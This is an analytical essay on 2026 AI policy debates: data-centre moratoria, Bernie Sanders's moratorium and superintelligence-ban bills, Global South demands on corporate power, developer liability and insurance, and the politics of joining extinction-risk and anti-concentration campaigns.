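Two coalitions from Africa, Asia and Latin America give priority to curbing corporate power. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), they told the United Nations in a joint statement in July 2026 that a handful of American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. That figure may be too high. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest American owners and all Chinese firms add up to about 76%, though they measure chips, not data centres. The coalitions want a binding treaty on transnational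 corporations and a "CERN for AI", a shared public computing facility named after the European physics laboratory.

They also want a moratorium, but on selling and using systems that endanger human rights, such as spyware and remote facial recognition. Their proposal would still allow developers to train models of any size.

| Statement | On catastrophe | On corporate power | What it would halt |
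|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society call | Cites warnings of an existential threat | Wants disclosure, certification and criminal liability | Development, deployment and sale of frontier AI |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Wants human control and off-switches | Opposes concentration, wants penalties for executives | Superintelligence |
| Global South statement | Has no demand about extinction | Wants a treaty on corporations and public compute | Sale and use of systems that endanger human rights |
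| AlgorithmWatch's position | Takes long-term risks seriously but rejects superintelligence as the main focus | Focuses on imbalances of power | Nothing |

A human rights framework can cover both concerns. The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers in September that the race for more powerful AI was increasing existential risks, and that humanity relied almost entirely on a few companies to make the right choices. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that he also listed discrimination and lost privacy among the harms already occurring. On this view, a biased benefits system and a catastrophe both violate people's rights, so in principle nobody has to choose between them, though a regulator with a limited budget would still have to decide which to investigate first.

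### Pausing data centres

Opponents of data centres want a pause too, mainly for local and economic reasons. In June 2026, more than 500 organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. Their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026), focuses on electricity prices, pollution and water, but also mentions lost jobs and "economic concentration".

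In a typical moratorium, a town or county stops approving data centres while it writes permanent rules. It may withhold zoning permits, water and sewer connections or, less often, electricity. A permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court because data centres are a legal use of land, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Developers can challenge a temporary ban by arguing that officials lacked the authority, skipped a required procedure or acted without evidence. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that some places have withdrawn or replaced their moratoria after such lawsuits.

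By mid-2026 about 100 cities, towns and counties had passed moratoria on data centres. *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, which Adelson wrote with the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, supports using the time to decide whether to subsidise data centres, how to charge them for power and water, and how the public can take part in choosing sites. Ohio, Oregon and Arizona have suspended some tax breaks without stopping construction.

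Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centres using more than 20 megawatts, but Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order in July, which was the first statewide moratorium in the country.

Voters also turned against data centres in the November elections. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states, while *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. On either count, the industry lost on nearly all the measures. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. Neither the votes nor the poll shows how many people want to stop frontier training, since someone can object to a data centre's noise and still use ChatGPT.

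### Bernie Sanders's bills

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has tried to connect local opposition to data centres with the fear of extinction. In March 2026, he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced the same bill in the House. The bill quotes Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction and the 2023 pause letter. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the gains, and let communities reject new sites. The laws would also have to prevent data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or receiving subsidies, and require them to create union jobs.

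*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The Associated Press expected neither chamber to advance the bill far, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

Sanders later targeted development directly. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, quoting their own safety pledges. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sanders's office, says the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building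 machines humans cannot control", which combines the complaint about concentrated power with the complaint about dangerous development.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than the Future of Life Institute does. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale do this. Since violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve their companies, Congress would need a more precise test.

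### Does stopping construction slow training?

A town's data center moratorium mostly moves construction elsewhere, because a company can choose among thousands of other places. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that local pauses won't slow construction nationally. Enough local pauses could still cause delays and raise costs.

A national halt would slow training, but not immediately. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity and uses 10 for its largest training run. At fourfold annual growth, roughly the recent rate, the largest run would need 40 units after a year and 160 after two. In the first year, the developer could find the extra 30 units by serving fewer customers. By the second year, it couldn't do the run even if it served no customers. It could rent more capacity from others for a while, and better algorithms would still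 improve its models. A one-year moratorium might therefore hurt customers more than it slowed frontier AI development.

The developer could also build abroad, at some risk. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). To prevent relocation, Sanders's bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that this would impose American labour and environmental priorities on unwilling partners. A country that shared Sanders's fear of superintelligence could still lose access to chips because it had no rule on union jobs.

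Moving a whole company would be much harder than building one site abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that a frontier developer would have to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. The government could also freeze the developer's assets. But a developer can rent computers in another country without moving its headquarters, so a construction ban would still need rules on where American companies may train models.

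The bill also covers more than AI. Asterisk notes that AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre work in 2025, and that ordinary business sites can have the power use and equipment the bill describes. The bill might therefore prevent a hospital group or bank from expanding its computer systems.

A ban on new data centres could increase concentration, the opposite of what many supporters want. Existing data centres would become more valuable, which would help the few companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Developers that rent compute would have to bid against each other for a fixed supply.

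David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, would go much further. In Townhall's *Trump’s Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (2026), he proposes that countries get rid of the compute behind frontier AI, and he notes that the data-centre build-out is already very unpopular. Removing the compute would stop companies from switching existing computers to training, and the biggest owners would lose the most. But it would also disrupt far more services, and each country would have to trust that others had given up their chips.

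### Measures that serve both aims

A public register of large compute use would help both sides. Sanders's bill already includes quarterly reports on each AI data centre's water, energy, wages and finances, and lets the energy secretary inspect sites, but it doesn't require operators to report what the computers are used for. If operators also had to report their largest customers and training runs, inspectors could check compliance with a pause, and competition authorities could see who controlled scarce capacity.

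Independent audits have even wider support. In September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluations, though the leaders of the United States and China weren't among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The same auditor could test a model for both hacking skills and discrimination. Most companies' own safety frameworks don't treat discrimination as a reason to stop.

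An audit achieves little if nothing happens when a model fails it. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn that weak rules can make the industry look responsible while it carries on as before. Their example is a Microsoft-backed law in Washington state that made audits of facial recognition optional, when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. They also fear a federal law that would require little more than disclosure and stop states from passing anything stricter.

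### Testing developer liability

Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm. If a filter costing $20 million would prevent $100 million of harm from sexual deepfakes, a company that must compensate victims in full saves $80 million by installing it. The company would have little financial reason to install the filter if it never had to pay victims.

Victims would still have to find out that AI had harmed them, prove it and afford a lawyer. Developer liability also wouldn't cover every harm. For example, the Dutch tax authority chose and used its own model, and the Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of abuse needed better pay and working conditions.

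Liability works less well for catastrophes. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that liability depends on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and no one could pay for an existential disaster. Even a disaster that most people survived could cost more than the company responsible was worth.

Suppose that a precaution lowers the annual chance of a $10 trillion accident from 2% to 1%. Its expected benefit to society is:

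$$0.01 \times \$10\text{ trillion} = \$100\text{ billion}$$

A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected saving from the precaution is only $15 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 billion on the precaution, although society would gain $100 billion. A start-up worth $1 billion would save just $10 million, so it has even less reason to be careful.

A government could make every developer buy insurance, but this would hurt competition. If each had to insure against $100 billion in damage with a 1% annual probability, the premium would have to be at least $1 billion a year to cover expected claims, which Google could afford but most start-ups couldn't. Requiring more insurance for more dangerous models would reduce this problem, provided someone could measure the danger.

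The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. The attack on Hugging Face fits his proposal, because ordinary compensation might be small compared with the harm a more capable group of agents could have done. Courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, and their estimates could vary wildly. But the company would have to pay before a larger disaster, which might leave no one alive to collect damages.

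Liability therefore suits present harms best. For catastrophes, it must be combined with audits and a power to stop development before the harm occurs. It may do nothing about concentration, or make it slightly worse.

### The case against a coalition

Combining two unpopular demands can gain votes or lose them. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 40 want a pause and 40 want a breakup, including 20 who want both. Neither bill can pass alone. A joint bill gets 60 votes if everyone who wants one part will accept the other, but only 20 if they won't.

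The post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* makes the pessimistic case. Its author shares many of Sanders's concerns but doubts that a temporary halt to construction would slow AI much, and fears that AI safety will become associated with weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism, which could make more important laws harder to pass. The Pro-Human AI Declaration avoided that association by recruiting conservatives as well, but it left out much of the detail that a law would need.

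According to a former PauseAI member, the group had hoped to recruit people through other concerns about AI and persuade them about the risk of extinction later, much as some people give up meat for the environment and then come to care about animals. But its material got no response from a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, and its media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The former member now thinks extinction should be at the centre of every protest, even one about a company's broken promise.

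This is one person's account of a few campaigns, and PauseAI may have chosen the wrong audience or message. It is also evidence more about recruitment than about coalitions, since an artists' union can support a law on audits without any of its members joining PauseAI.

Groups concerned with present harms have their own reason to hesitate, since signing a demand to ban superintelligence may seem to confirm that companies are about to build it. AlgorithmWatch objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because the debate then turns to how to control it rather than whether to build it. Demanding a ban partly addresses that objection by treating the technology as something people can refuse, but it still draws attention to what AI might do one day. The September moratorium call handles this better because it defines frontier AI by the harm it could cause, so a group can sign without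 accepting any prediction about superintelligence.

Groups that form a coalition also take on each other's opponents. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, a hostile newsletter article, portrays extinction campaigners and opponents of data centres as a single movement with rich donors and a hidden plan for censorship. Residents worried about their electricity bills may not want to answer that accusation, especially if they have never thought about extinction.
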